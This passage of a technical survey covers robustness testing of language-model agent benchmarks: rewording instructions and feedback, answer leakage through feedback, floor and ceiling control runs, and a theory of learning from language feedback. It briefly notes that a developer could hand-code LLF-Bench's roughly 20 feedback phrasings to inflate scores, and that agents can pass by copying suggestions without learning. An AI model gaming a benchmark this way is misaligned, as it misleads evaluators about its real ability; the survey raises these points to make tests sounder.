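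A comparison would also have needed more episodes. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 played 10 episodes per problem set, except in ALFWorld, where they played 50 because the tasks vary so much. The other models played 50 episodes on every problem set. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the standard error of the success rate is 16 percentage points with 10 episodes and 7 with 50. The difference in success rate between two independent sets of 50 episodes has a standard error of 10 points, so a 10-point drop after rewording could easily be chance. Using the same maps in both conditions would make the comparison more precise.

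### Later uses of the benchmark

Researchers have since used LLF-Bench mostly as a source of tasks with written feedback, and less to test whether agents memorise. Its poem task also appears in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (2024), where one language model writes a prompt for a second, which writes the poem. The first model uses feedback on the syllable counts to revise the prompt, while the second sees only the prompt and the task. LLF-Bench was meant to discourage prompt tuning, but this use is legitimate because the first model tunes the prompt during the test and learns from the feedback.

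*Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (2024) used three of the Meta-World tasks to test a method in which GPT-4 writes and revises the Python code that controls the robot arm. Every training episode started from the same initial conditions, but the best version of the code also worked from 10 new ones in testing. Training on a single starting point may have been enough because the code could read the positions of the arm and the goal from the observation. The experiment didn't compare fixed with varied wording.

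*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025), a theoretical paper that builds on the benchmark's setting, proposes a measure called the transfer eluder dimension. Roughly, it is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after feedback on all the earlier ones. If it is small, a single piece of feedback reveals a lot about the hidden reward, and an agent can learn faster from feedback than from rewards alone.

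Of the studies that use LLF-Bench, the one by Li and colleagues is the most informative about wording. It tested a search method called TRACE on the movie and poem tasks. TRACE treats the user's wishes as hidden requirements, such as "from the 1990s". It guesses a requirement, tries several answers that satisfy it, and adopts it only if the feedback never contradicts it. The stronger of two versions satisfied 90% of 100 simulated movie users and succeeded in every haiku and tanka run. The best prompted agents based on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, reached 26% on movies, 20% on haiku and 4% on tanka when they read the ordinary feedback.

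These agents had smaller budgets than TRACE. In a fairer comparison on the movie task, all agents had the same information about violated requirements and were limited to 20 recommendation lists each. TRACE reached 73% and the best prompted agent reached 42%.

In these tests, TRACE interpreted the feedback with search patterns rather than a language model. Li and colleagues wrote the patterns for each environment's feedback templates, and the patterns turned a matching sentence into a requirement in a standard format. When they had Qwen3-4B check for contradictions instead, the success rate of the weaker version on movies fell from 51% to 12%. A stronger model would probably read the feedback better, so the size of the drop may be due more to Qwen3-4B than to the task. Li and colleagues are open about the patterns and don't claim that TRACE understands language. But a developer could use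 the same technique to score highly on LLF-Bench with rewording switched on, since about 20 phrasings per type of feedback are few enough to cover by hand.

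## Rewording the instruction

LLF-Bench can reword the task at every reset, but its developers didn't measure how much this lowers an agent's score. On other benchmarks, researchers have since measured losses from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points, depending mostly on which words change.

### Three ways to produce rewordings

The simplest way is to write the alternatives by hand, as LLF-Bench's developers mostly did. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) uses five versions of a prompt. Two list the same sections in different orders, one marks the sections with XML-style tags, and one is running prose. The fifth, kept for testing, has new section names and another order. A person can read all five and see exactly how they differ, but writing them takes time, so such sets stay small.

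A second way is to list the kinds of rewording that a language allows and produce one of each kind for every task. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, did this for ALFWorld, the text game about household tasks. ALFWorld builds its instructions from only 12 templates, and agents normally meet the same templates in training and in testing. The researchers made their version, ALFWorld-Para, in four steps:

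1. They split each template into the request and the names of the objects.
2. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, reworded the request in nine ways and the names in two.
3. A language model with a separate checking prompt rejected candidates that changed the task, sounded unnatural or didn't fit their type.
4. A program joined the accepted parts, using stored forms such as "an apple" and "apples" to keep the grammar right.

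The table shows each type for the instruction "put a book in sidetable".

| Part | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Added word | directly put a book in the sidetable |
| Request | Other verb | set a book in the sidetable |
| Request | Two linked clauses | grasp a book and put it in the sidetable |
| Request | Subordinate clause | having found a book, put it in the sidetable |
| Request | Need | I want a book inside the sidetable |
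| Request | Polite request | could you put a book in the sidetable? |
| Request | Permission | may I get a book moved into the sidetable? |
| Request | Question | is the book in the sidetable yet? |
| Request | Hint | the sidetable is currently missing a book |
| Names | Added word | put a hardcover book in the accent side table |
| Names | Synonym | put a novel in the end table |

Combining each of the nine request types with each of the two name types adds 18 types to these 11, so every goal has 29 rewordings and the 226 goals have 6,554. Keeping the types separate lets an experimenter see which one lowers performance. The rewordings are easy to produce, but testing them takes many more episodes. One pass takes 6,554 instead of 226, and the researchers made three passes with each agent. The method also needs instructions that can be split cleanly into parts, so Kim and colleagues ruled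 out the online shop WebShop, whose instructions are free text.

The third way, which works on any text, is to ask a language model to paraphrase the whole instruction. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write five versions of every task, with the typos, abbreviations and half-sentences of real users. This method is quick, but the experimenter has less control over what changes. One of their examples is a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In one paraphrase, the user already knows that the tower is in France and asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out either. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve all the information and filtered out formatting leftovers and texts of fewer than ten characters, but neither measure would catch an addition like this one.

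### What ALFWorld-Para found

Kim and colleagues trained or obtained agents based on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, each fine-tuned with one of four reinforcement-learning methods (PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA). For comparison, they prompted five language models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. They took the goals from the part of ALFWorld that resembles the training tasks, so only the wording should have been new to the trained agents.

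Every agent's success rate fell with the reworded instructions, by between 21% and 52% of its original value. The table gives success rates in percent for a selection of agents. The last two columns separate the rewordings that keep the object names from those that replace them with synonyms.

| Agent | Original | All rewordings | Names unchanged | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B | 95.8 | 61.8 | 89.2 | 12.1 |
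| StraTA-7B | 92.1 | 62.5 | 89.6 | 15.0 |
| PPO-7B | 86.0 | 49.8 | 73.5 | 10.6 |
| GRPO-7B | 75.8 | 50.9 | 68.4 | 19.7 |
| StraTA-1.5B | 91.6 | 53.2 | 84.4 | 7.0 |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 84.4 | 53.8 | 78.3 | 18.2 |
| PPO-1.5B | 56.5 | 27.1 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 82.1 | 60.1 | 77.5 | 31.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 (24B), prompted | 80.7 | 63.8 | 76.5 | 44.2 |

Some rankings reversed. PPO-7B beat GRPO-7B by 10.2 points on the original instructions but lost to it by 1.1 on the reworded ones. StraTA-1.5B went from 7.2 points ahead of GiGPO-1.5B to 0.6 behind. These small new leads could easily be due to chance, but the disappearance of a ten-point lead is harder to explain that way. Mistral Small 3, which trailed the best trained agent by 15 points on the original instructions, had the highest score on the reworded ones. Anyone who chose a training method or a model by its ordinary ALFWorld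 score would have been selecting partly for familiarity with 12 templates.

Synonyms cause most of GiGPO-7B's loss. The 10 of the 29 types that contain them account for about 85% of it. On the other 19 types, the agent would have scored about 88%, a relative drop of 8% instead of 35%. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of types the researchers chose. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) similarly warns that a single score for robustness to language depends on how the test's designers built the rewordings. Its robot models' success on one set of paraphrases ranged from 51% to 82%.

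### Knowing a word and acting on it

Kim and colleagues tested whether training on so few templates had made the models forget what other words mean, which could explain the failures with synonyms. In a multiple-choice quiz, they gave each model a list of the 82 kinds of object in the game and asked which one each of the benchmark's 111 replacement names referred to. The 7B models answered nearly 80% correctly and the 1.5B models about half, compared with 1.2% for guessing. Reinforcement learning hardly changed these figures. Most of the names that the 7B models got wrong under every wording of the question were rare expressions, such as "range eye" for a stove burner.

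When the target object was in view, the trained agents picked it up at more than 90% of steps if the instruction used the game's own name for it, but at only 20% to 56% of steps if the instruction used a synonym.

The quiz is easier than the game in one important respect, because it lists all the objects. In the game, an agent looking for a novel that sees "book 3" on the dining table can't tell whether an unopened drawer contains something labelled "novel". Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents know the words but have trouble connecting them to the objects they come across.

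Some of this hesitation is reasonable, because not every book is a novel. The researchers explicitly invited Gemini to use more specific names, such as "gala" for an apple or "merlot" for a wine bottle, and an agent can't tell from the game's labels whether an apple is a gala. Part of the drop therefore comes from a harder search problem rather than from memorised wording.

Still, the agents could have done much better with the information they had. Kim and colleagues added a small program to the harness, BINDIntent, that finds the observed label closest in meaning to the word in the instruction. It estimates the probability p that an object the agent hasn't seen yet would be a worse match. If k places remain unopened, the current match stays the best with a probability of about

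p^k

With p = 0.9, the probability is 35% with ten unopened drawers and 81% with two. The program becomes more likely to replace the word as this probability rises, changing "novel" to "book" before the model reads the instruction. This raised GiGPO-7B's success rate with synonyms from 12.1% to 57.6% without retraining. A version that always substituted the closest label immediately reached 41.9% with synonyms, but it lowered success with unchanged names from 89.2% to 62.5% because it chose a wrong object before the right one had appeared.

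Synonyms also lowered scores the most in ScienceWorld, a text game with science tasks. Four trained agents averaged 50.9 points with the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 with reworded requests, and 29.9 with synonyms.

Robot models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, show a similar gap between the information they hold and how they act. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that rewording the instructions cut the success rate of one small model, SmolVLA, from 72% to 4.5%. In another model, VLA-Adapter, they compared the movement that followed a reworded instruction with the movements for all ten original instructions in the same scene. It was closest to the movement for the matching original instruction in 67.5% of cases, against 10% by chance, so information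 about the task had survived the rewording.

Yin and Zhang then ran the same scenes with the original and the reworded instruction. They replaced the internal features from the reworded instruction with those from the original just before the last block of the part of the model that generates movements. This raised success from 60% to 96%. The rewording had shifted the features slightly, and that part, which had trained on only one phrasing per task, couldn't handle the shift.

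### When the rewording is a different task

All of these results assume that the new text still sets the same task. Aissi and colleagues state this precisely as a requirement that, for every goal, the best possible policy can earn as much reward with one version of the prompt as with any other. "Is the book in the sidetable yet?" meets this condition, because an ideal agent that knows every ALFWorld instruction is a request to do something would move the book.

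But a person who asks this question may just want to know, and "no" would be a good answer. ALFWorld has no way to reward an answer, so an agent that takes the question literally fails. Kim and colleagues included questions and hints to test whether agents infer what the user wants. This ability is useful, but it has little to do with handling "set" in place of "put", and an average over both hides the difference. Among the request types, questions and hints caused the largest drops in ALFWorld. They did much less harm in ScienceWorld, where an instruction has several steps and the researchers reworded only one, so the agent could still learn what to do from the rest.

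Before any agent had run, three people from Kim and colleagues' research group compared 328 of the rewordings with the originals. At least two of the three accepted 324, and after reviewing every disagreement the researchers counted 319 (97.3%) as equivalent. However, the three were told to accept a pair even if one of the two was a question, so their agreement doesn't show that people would take the question as a command. They also had a list of the environment's objects, which the agent doesn't have.

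The nine faulty pairs all came from replaced words, such as "saucepan" for a pot or "cackleberry" for an egg. Even if all nine belonged to the synonym types, they would be only about 8% of the synonym pairs in the sample, far too few to explain a fall from 89% to 12%. The researchers kept these words in the benchmark to cover rare vocabulary.

A more thorough check would catch the leaked answer about Paris, the ambiguous gala and the literal question. It could go as follows:

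1. Write down the facts that the success test depends on. In ALFWorld, these are the object, the destination, the number of objects and any treatment such as heating.
2. Show the rewording, without the original, to a person or to a language model other than the one that wrote it, and ask for the same facts. If one is missing or wrong, reject the rewording.
3. Compare it with the original and reject it if it gives away part of the solution.
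4. Repeat the second step with only the information that the agent has at the start of an episode. If readers now hesitate between objects, put the rewording in a separate group for ambiguous names.
5. Ask readers whether they would act on the text, answer it or ask what the user means. Put those that most readers wouldn't act on in a separate group for inferring intent.
6. Have people check a random sample of each group before anyone sees an agent's score, and publish the error rate. If they find no errors in 300 texts, the true rate is probably below 1%.

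A language model can do most of the second and third steps with little human effort. The human check takes the most work; ALFWorld-Para, for example, needed 984 judgements to cover 5% of its texts. Putting difficult wordings in a separate group lets the designer keep them without mixing them into the score for plain paraphrases.

### Training on one prompt or on several

Environments that vary their wording can also be used for training, and Aissi and colleagues tested whether this makes agents less dependent on a particular prompt. They used reinforcement learning to train three small language models: Flan-T5 with 78 million parameters, Flan-T5 with 780 million, and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion. The environments were BabyAI-Text, a grid world that the agent has to explore, and TWC-Medium, a household game that requires common sense. The prompts differed in the layout of the whole text, including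 the observations and the list of possible actions.

After training on a single prompt, both Flan-T5 models succeeded in more than 90% of TWC-Medium episodes with that prompt, up from at most 45% before training. With some of the other prompts, success fell by about 30%. The researchers call this prompt overfitting. Training on four prompts, with one chosen at random for each episode, made scores more even across prompts, but they remained lower than those of an agent trained and tested on one prompt.

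The models' internal representations suggest why. In the smallest model, the representations of two different situations in the same layout had a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The same situation in two layouts had a similarity of only 0.38. Training on all four prompts barely changed these numbers. The model had apparently learned to use each layout separately, without learning that the layouts contained the same information.

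To correct this, Aissi and colleagues added a penalty to the training, known as a contrastive loss. The agent still plays with one prompt only, but the program also writes the situations it meets in the other three layouts. Let d be the squared distance between two internal representations. The penalty is

max(0, d(same situation, different layouts) − d(different situations, same layout) + 1)

It becomes zero once the first distance is at least 1 less than the second, so training pushes the model to represent a situation by its content. In the smallest model, the similarity between layouts rose from 0.38 to 0.81.

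The agents were tested on a fifth prompt, which none of them had seen. In TWC-Medium, adding the penalty to ordinary training on four prompts raised the smallest model's success rate from 77% to 92%. The other two models improved from 80% to 86% and from 66% to 76%. The penalty also helped with questions about the environment, raising accuracy at counting objects from 25% to 52%, so the benefit may go beyond tolerance of new layouts.

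One unseen prompt is a narrow test, and these models are several generations old. The layouts also all use the same object names, so we don't know whether the penalty would help with synonyms. The 77% is probably the more useful result for a benchmark designer. The smallest model did significantly worse on the fifth prompt than on the four it was trained on, so a test that reused the training phrasings would have overestimated its performance.

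### Rephrasing and tool faults in commercial models

Rabanser and colleagues tested much stronger models, 15 in all, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest date from early 2024 and the newest, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from spring 2026. The models worked on 165 questions from GAIA, which call for web searches and file handling, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers measured robustness to rewording as

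min(accuracy with reworded tasks ÷ accuracy with original tasks, 1)

and used the same formula for two other disturbances: faults in the tools, such as timeouts, and changes in data formats, such as renamed fields. Most models scored close to 1 on these two. Robustness to rewording varied widely between models, although the latest ones were generally somewhat better. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, whereas several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a customer-service agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited harm. On GAIA, it can send the agent off on a completely different web search.

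Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures yet struggle with rewording, but their test of technical failures was mild. The program injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. A fault reached the agent only if all three retries failed, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls, whereas every reworded task gave the agent new text. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that rewording is harder for agents than broken tools, though the variation between models is still informative.

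The cap at 1 also distorts the measure a little. If wording makes no difference to a model, chance may still give a ratio of 0.95 on one benchmark and 1.05 on another. The cap lowers their average from 1 to 0.975, which looks like a small weakness. A paired comparison of phrasings on the same tasks avoids this.

A perfect score can also mislead, because an agent can get one while ignoring its instruction, as the maze script does. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that robot models that succeeded in more than 90% of standard tests produced the same output when the instruction was corrupt or consisted of meaningless tokens. To rule out that an agent is ignoring its instruction, an experimenter can keep the scene and change what the instruction asks for. Yin and Zhang did this with π0.5, a large robot model that they had modified. When its main language component received the instruction for a different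 task, success at the original task fell from 75.6% to 2.9%, so the model was using the instruction.

### When the harness misreads the request

Rewording an instruction sometimes lowers the score even though the model understands the new version, because the code around the model depends on the old wording. Suppose a harness for the maze adds a prompt with advice on mazes whenever the instruction contains the words "Find the exit". If the instruction becomes "Get out of the maze", the model doesn't receive the advice and its score drops.

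Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured a failure of this kind in a harness that uses a language model for the matching instead of a text search. In their test, a user guides an agent through a purchasing project over 44 turns and asks for the steps out of order. The agent has to carry out each step once, wait if an earlier step is missing, and leave out cancelled steps. The researchers compared four set-ups. In the first, the agent sees only the conversation, and in the second it also sees an accurate checklist. In the other two, the harness uses a separate call to the same language model to match the user's request to a step, then shows the agent whether that step is due, blocked, done or cancelled. The strictest set-up also rejects attempts to record a step that breaks the rules.

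A different language model then reworded all the user's requests. The table gives the percentage of projects that the agent completed without error.

| Set-up | Original requests | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 41 | 50 |
| Conversation and checklist | 62 | 61 |
| Harness matches the request and directs the agent | 92 | 58 |
| Harness also blocks forbidden steps | 100 | 78 |

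The changes in the first two rows could be due to chance. The losses in the other two come from errors in the matching, even though it was still about 97.6% accurate. If errors are independent, only about 35% of projects get through 44 turns without an error. Many errors do no harm, but if the harness confuses two steps and reports that a step is done when it is still due, an agent that follows the feedback will skip it.

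The first two rows show that the model handled the reworded requests without loss when it read them in context. Someone who saw only the last two rows, which use the same requests, would probably conclude that the model is sensitive to wording. Benchmark users can make the same comparison by running an agent with its matching component switched off and recording what the harness passes to the model. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that a harness show which step it has matched, and prompt the user when it can't find one.

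## Rewording the feedback and checking that it is used

An agent that ignores its feedback will score the same however the feedback is worded, so a test that rewords the feedback also needs to check whether the agent uses it.

### Five types of feedback

Cheng and colleagues took three categories of feedback from education research: comments on current performance, explanations of past behaviour and suggestions for future behaviour. They split the last two into positive and negative, giving five types. The examples here are for the nine-room maze with the exit in the north-east corner.

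| Type | Setting in LLF-Bench | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in words | `r` | You are not at the exit yet. Your reward is 0. |
| Explanation of a good action | `hp` | Going north was right, because it took you closer to the exit. |
| Explanation of a bad action | `hn` | Going south was a mistake, because it took you away from the exit. |
| Suggestion of a good action | `fp` | Go east next. |
| Warning against a bad action | `fn` | Don't go west next. |

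The feedback types differ in how much they reveal. After a first move north, the exit could still be in any of the four corners if the agent receives only the reward, but the explanation narrows it to the two northern ones. The suggestion gives the agent its next move, so it does not need to work out where the exit is.

Users can choose any combination of feedback types or one of three general settings. With `a`, the agent receives every type the environment supports. With `m`, it receives a random selection at each step, and with `n` it receives none. Six of the eight problem sets support all five types. The parking task has no suggestions or warnings, and Meta-World has no warnings.

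### Changing the wording or the content

Drawing a new template changes only the wording. For example, "Going north was right" might become "You did well to head north". The `m` setting changes the content, so the agent might get a suggestion at one step and only a reward at the next. If both vary at once, a low score could come from unfamiliar phrases or from missing information, so an experimenter should vary one at a time.

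Xi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, varied the content and wording of feedback separately during training. They trained small networks on recorded episodes from four simulated environments, including ALFWorld with LLF-Bench's feedback templates. The average score was 37.95% without language. It rose to 47.81% with explanations and suggestions in a single phrasing, and to 57.95% when GPT-4 paraphrased the same feedback in many ways. Varying the wording added about as much to the score as giving the feedback in a single phrasing. A pretrained language model might gain less, because it can already match differently worded sentences that mean the same thing.

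The content of feedback can matter a great deal for language models too. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* found that they are especially good at improving an answer when the feedback gives the direction in which to change it. LLF-Bench's optimisation tasks provide such feedback by computing the function's slope and describing it in words. Scores on these tasks are hard to compare if one agent received the direction and another received only the function's value.

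### How feedback gives the answer away

When feedback includes suggestions, an agent can succeed at a learning task by following them without learning. In the maze, a program that makes any first move and then obeys every suggestion always gets out within four moves, without storing anything about where the exit is. LLF-Bench's version of ALFWorld generates its feedback from an optimal sequence of actions for the episode, so an agent that copies the suggestions is largely replaying a solution. This is why Cheng and colleagues call their results with all feedback types a "skyline".

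A designer can leave out the suggestions, as the "baseline" setting does, or add a second attempt. After an episode with feedback, the designer resets the environment with the same seed and turns feedback off, but lets the agent keep its memory. An agent that has learned where the exit is can go straight there, while the program that only follows suggestions no longer receives any. An agent could also pass by repeating its earlier moves, so the second attempt should start the agent in a different room.

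Another option is to mask the answer in the feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) let models retry exam questions up to ten times, with feedback from a second model that knew the correct answer. A filter masked the final answer wherever it appeared in full, but left the intermediate steps. This prevents simple copying, though a hint that stops just short of the answer may still solve most of the problem for the model.

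In a multiple-choice test, even the bare message "wrong" rules out an option. With four options, an agent that never repeats a rejected answer is right by the fourth attempt. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested often stuck to one or two options despite the feedback, so they made little use of elimination, but a more systematic agent could exploit it.

The wording of feedback can also reveal information that the designer meant to withhold. Suppose an experiment is meant to give suggestions without judging past actions. If the template is "Go east next" after a good move and "Go east instead" after a bad one, the last word reveals which it was. If the environment explains only good actions, a missing explanation reveals that the action was not good. Adding paraphrases won't help if the environment draws them from separate pools for success and failure, because a program can learn which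 phrases belong to which pool.

To check whether the wording of the feedback reveals if the last action was good, a designer can blank out the directions and room names and train a simple classifier to predict this from the remaining text. If the classifier beats guessing and the feedback was not supposed to contain a judgement, good and bad actions need to share one pool of feedback wordings.

### A floor and a ceiling for the score

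A high score with feedback doesn't show that the feedback helped. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to difficult questions about programming, mathematics and logic, then asked models to improve the answers with and without feedback on the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

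An experimenter can find out how much the feedback contributes by running the same agent three times on the same set of seeds:

1. The floor run has the basic instruction and no feedback. In LLF-Bench this is the `n` setting, which Cheng and colleagues provide for debugging.
2. The ordinary run has the basic instruction and feedback.
3. The ceiling run has feedback and a complete instruction, which reveals the best policy.

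Each control run then differs from the ordinary run in one respect. The ordinary score can be placed between the other two:

share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A share of 0 means the agent did no better with feedback than without it, and a share of 1 means it did as well as when it had the solution. The share is an illustration, not an LLF-Bench metric, and the success rates in the table are invented.

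| Agent | Floor | Ordinary score | Ceiling | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar feedback wording | 20% | 65% | 95% | 45 / 75 = 0.60 |
| A, new feedback wording | 20% | 50% | 95% | 30 / 75 = 0.40 |
| B, familiar feedback wording | 50% | 65% | 95% | 15 / 45 = 0.33 |

Agents A and B have the same ordinary score, but A gets much more of it from the feedback. A loses a third of that benefit when the feedback is reworded. B may learn just as well as A, because an agent in the floor run still sees the rooms and can learn the map by exploring. Such learning counts towards the floor, so the share measures only the use of feedback.

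The floor run would also test Cheng and colleagues' claim that some of their environments can't be solved without learning. The floor should be close to chance in a shuffled bandit, but it might be high in the poem task, which would leave little room to measure learning.

If we take 100% as the ceiling in the experiment with planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash closed 0.68 of the gap open to it and Qwen3-8B closed 0.61. These shares are similar, even though Qwen3-8B gained almost four times as many percentage points.

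The share becomes unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close together. With 100 independent episodes per run, the share of 0.60 in the first row has a standard error of about 0.07. With the same number of episodes, if the floor were 85%, the ordinary score 90% and the ceiling 95%, the share would be 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.37.

The ceiling is also accurate only if the agent uses the solution it is given. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in three benchmarks, as a file or a documented command. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, agents saw the command's description in more than 90% of runs but used the command in fewer than 7%. One model's success rate, that of gpt-oss-120b, rose only from 40.5% to 43.1%. Taking 43.1% as the ceiling would badly underestimate what that model could do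 by following the solution. The agents may not have expected a solution there, or may have treated it as off limits. It is safer to put the solution in the instruction and check the episode record to see whether the agent follows it.

Jiang and colleagues used a different ceiling, the accuracy a model would reach if it followed all the feedback it received. The best models ended 15–25% below it on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of science questions. These models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 or before, so the shortfall is weak evidence about current ones.

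All three runs need a reliable test of success. A language-model judge preferred the answer written with feedback in only 54.6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, even when that answer alone had fixed the planted error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that models have trouble judging corrections they couldn't have made themselves. LLF-Bench avoids this problem by scoring agents with the environment's hidden reward.

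One more run can show whether the agent uses the content of the feedback or just does better with any text. The experimenter gives the agent feedback from a maze with a different exit. An agent that follows this feedback should do worse than in the floor run, while one that ignores it should do about the same.

### Disturbing one source of information at a time

Feedback is only one of the texts an agent relies on. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, published in October 2026, disturbed four others, one at a time:

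- the user's request
- the procedures and policies for the task
- the context carried over from earlier conversation
- the tool contract, which describes the available tools and how to call them

The three changes made to each target were removing necessary information, adding irrelevant information and introducing an error, which gives 12 combinations. Language models wrote the changes and checked that each changed task kept its goal and could still be solved. If information was missing, the agent could ask the user for it.

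Ten models worked on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with one altered version for each combination of model and task. APEX-Agents covers work in banking, consulting and law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers work across software applications and counts only complete successes. The table shows average scores before and after the changes for some of the models.

| Model | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
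|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 34.0 → 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 32.0 → 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 32.0 → 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 28.0 → 21.4 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 | 25.0 → 18.4 |

The averages fell by 21.8% and 26.4% of their original values. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest on the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks but lost the most, so the ordinary score was a poor guide to robustness.

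Xu and colleagues' main finding is that the target matters more than the type of change. They compared which tasks suffered under each pair of combinations. The average correlation was 0.45 for pairs with the same target, 0.37 for pairs with the same type and 0.39 for pairs with neither in common. Sharing a target therefore made a small difference, and sharing a type made no detectable difference. The confidence intervals for the advantage of a shared target start at about zero, so this is weak support for a general rule.

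The most harmful target also varied by benchmark. Changes to procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, and changes to the user's request did the most on Toolathlon, mainly when information was missing.

AgentPerturb leaves the tools' replies unchanged, so it tests feedback only indirectly. With the model Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered success by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. Xu and colleagues point out that a call to a falsely described tool still works, so no error message alerts the agent. The comparison is rough because each group contains only 19 to 23 cases and the tasks differ between groups. Agents also sometimes ignore an explicit report that an action failed.

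*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) alters tool replies by making tools fail or return incomplete, false, misleading or superfluous information. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 normally, 0.72 with disturbed user messages and 0.61 with disturbed tool replies. Every other model tested on τ²-bench also lost more from disturbed tool replies than from disturbed user messages. On a second benchmark, VitaBench, GPT-5.2 fell from 0.53 to 0.45 with either type of disturbance.

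Rabanser and colleagues found rewording more harmful than tool faults, but few of their faults reached the agent. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, tuned their disturbances to harm a strong model, o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The two results are compatible, because false content is a much harder test than a brief failure or a new phrasing.

### When feedback is enough to learn from

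*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* works out when an agent can learn to maximise a reward that it never sees. In each round, the agent chooses an action and reads some feedback. A hypothesis is a description of the task that is complete enough to determine the reward and the feedback for every action. In a maze where each action is a whole route, "the exit is in the north-east corner" could be one. The theory makes three main assumptions:

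- The true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, and the agent can work out how good any action would be under each one.
- The agent can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback.
- The feedback is unbiased, so on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

The feedback must also contain useful information. Random text rules out no hypothesis, so the agent never learns which action is best. A faithful rewording keeps all the information. Under this theory, if an agent's score falls after such a rewording, it is probably because the agent can no longer check its hypotheses against the text.

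The transfer eluder dimension measures how long an agent can remain uncertain about rewards despite the feedback. The paper calculates it for an agent that must find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, with S options for each. The last column of the table gives the results for L = 5 and S = 10, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback | Growth of the dimension | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is correct | S^L | 100,000 |
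| Position of the first mistake | S × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The complete correct sequence | constant | 1 |

If the agent receives only a verdict on the whole sequence, it may have to try every combination. If it is told where the first mistake is, it can work out one step at a time, and with a correction it no longer has to search for the right option. The last row is the easiest learning problem in the theory, but in a benchmark that feedback would give away the answer.

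The paper also proves that, by this measure, language feedback is no harder to learn from than the reward itself if the feedback lets the agent tell apart any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. Feedback can be useful without meeting this condition, for example if it names the best action but reveals nothing about the others.

HELiX, the paper's learning algorithm, repeats three steps:

1. Keep the hypotheses that are consistent with the feedback so far.
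2. If one action is best under all of them, take it.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis promises, and read the new feedback.

If the theory's assumptions hold and the dimension is finite, the total reward lost over T rounds, compared with always choosing the best action, grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4). The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

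In the practical version, a language model proposes several hypotheses, suggests an action for each and scores every action under every hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this method earned more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than prompting for one hypothesis and one action. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

The dimension is not always a reliable measure of difficulty. If the feedback names the best action while the rewards are arbitrary, the dimension is infinite, yet HELiX solves the task in one step. A benchmark designer also can't estimate the dimension directly for a language model, so it can't replace the floor and ceiling runs.

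## Redrawing the hidden structure of the environment

Rewording an instruction or a line of feedback doesn't change which action is right. Redrawing the latent parameters does, so an agent with a stored answer fails unless the draw happens to match it. Designers use three operations for this:

- Permuting labels. The environment keeps its parts but gives them different names. In the nine-room maze, button A might lead north in one episode and west in the next.
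- Resampling structure. The generator draws new connections between the parts, such as which rooms have an open door between them.
- Resampling the rule or the reward. The rooms and buttons stay the same, but the exit moves to another corner, or an object that used to earn points now costs them.

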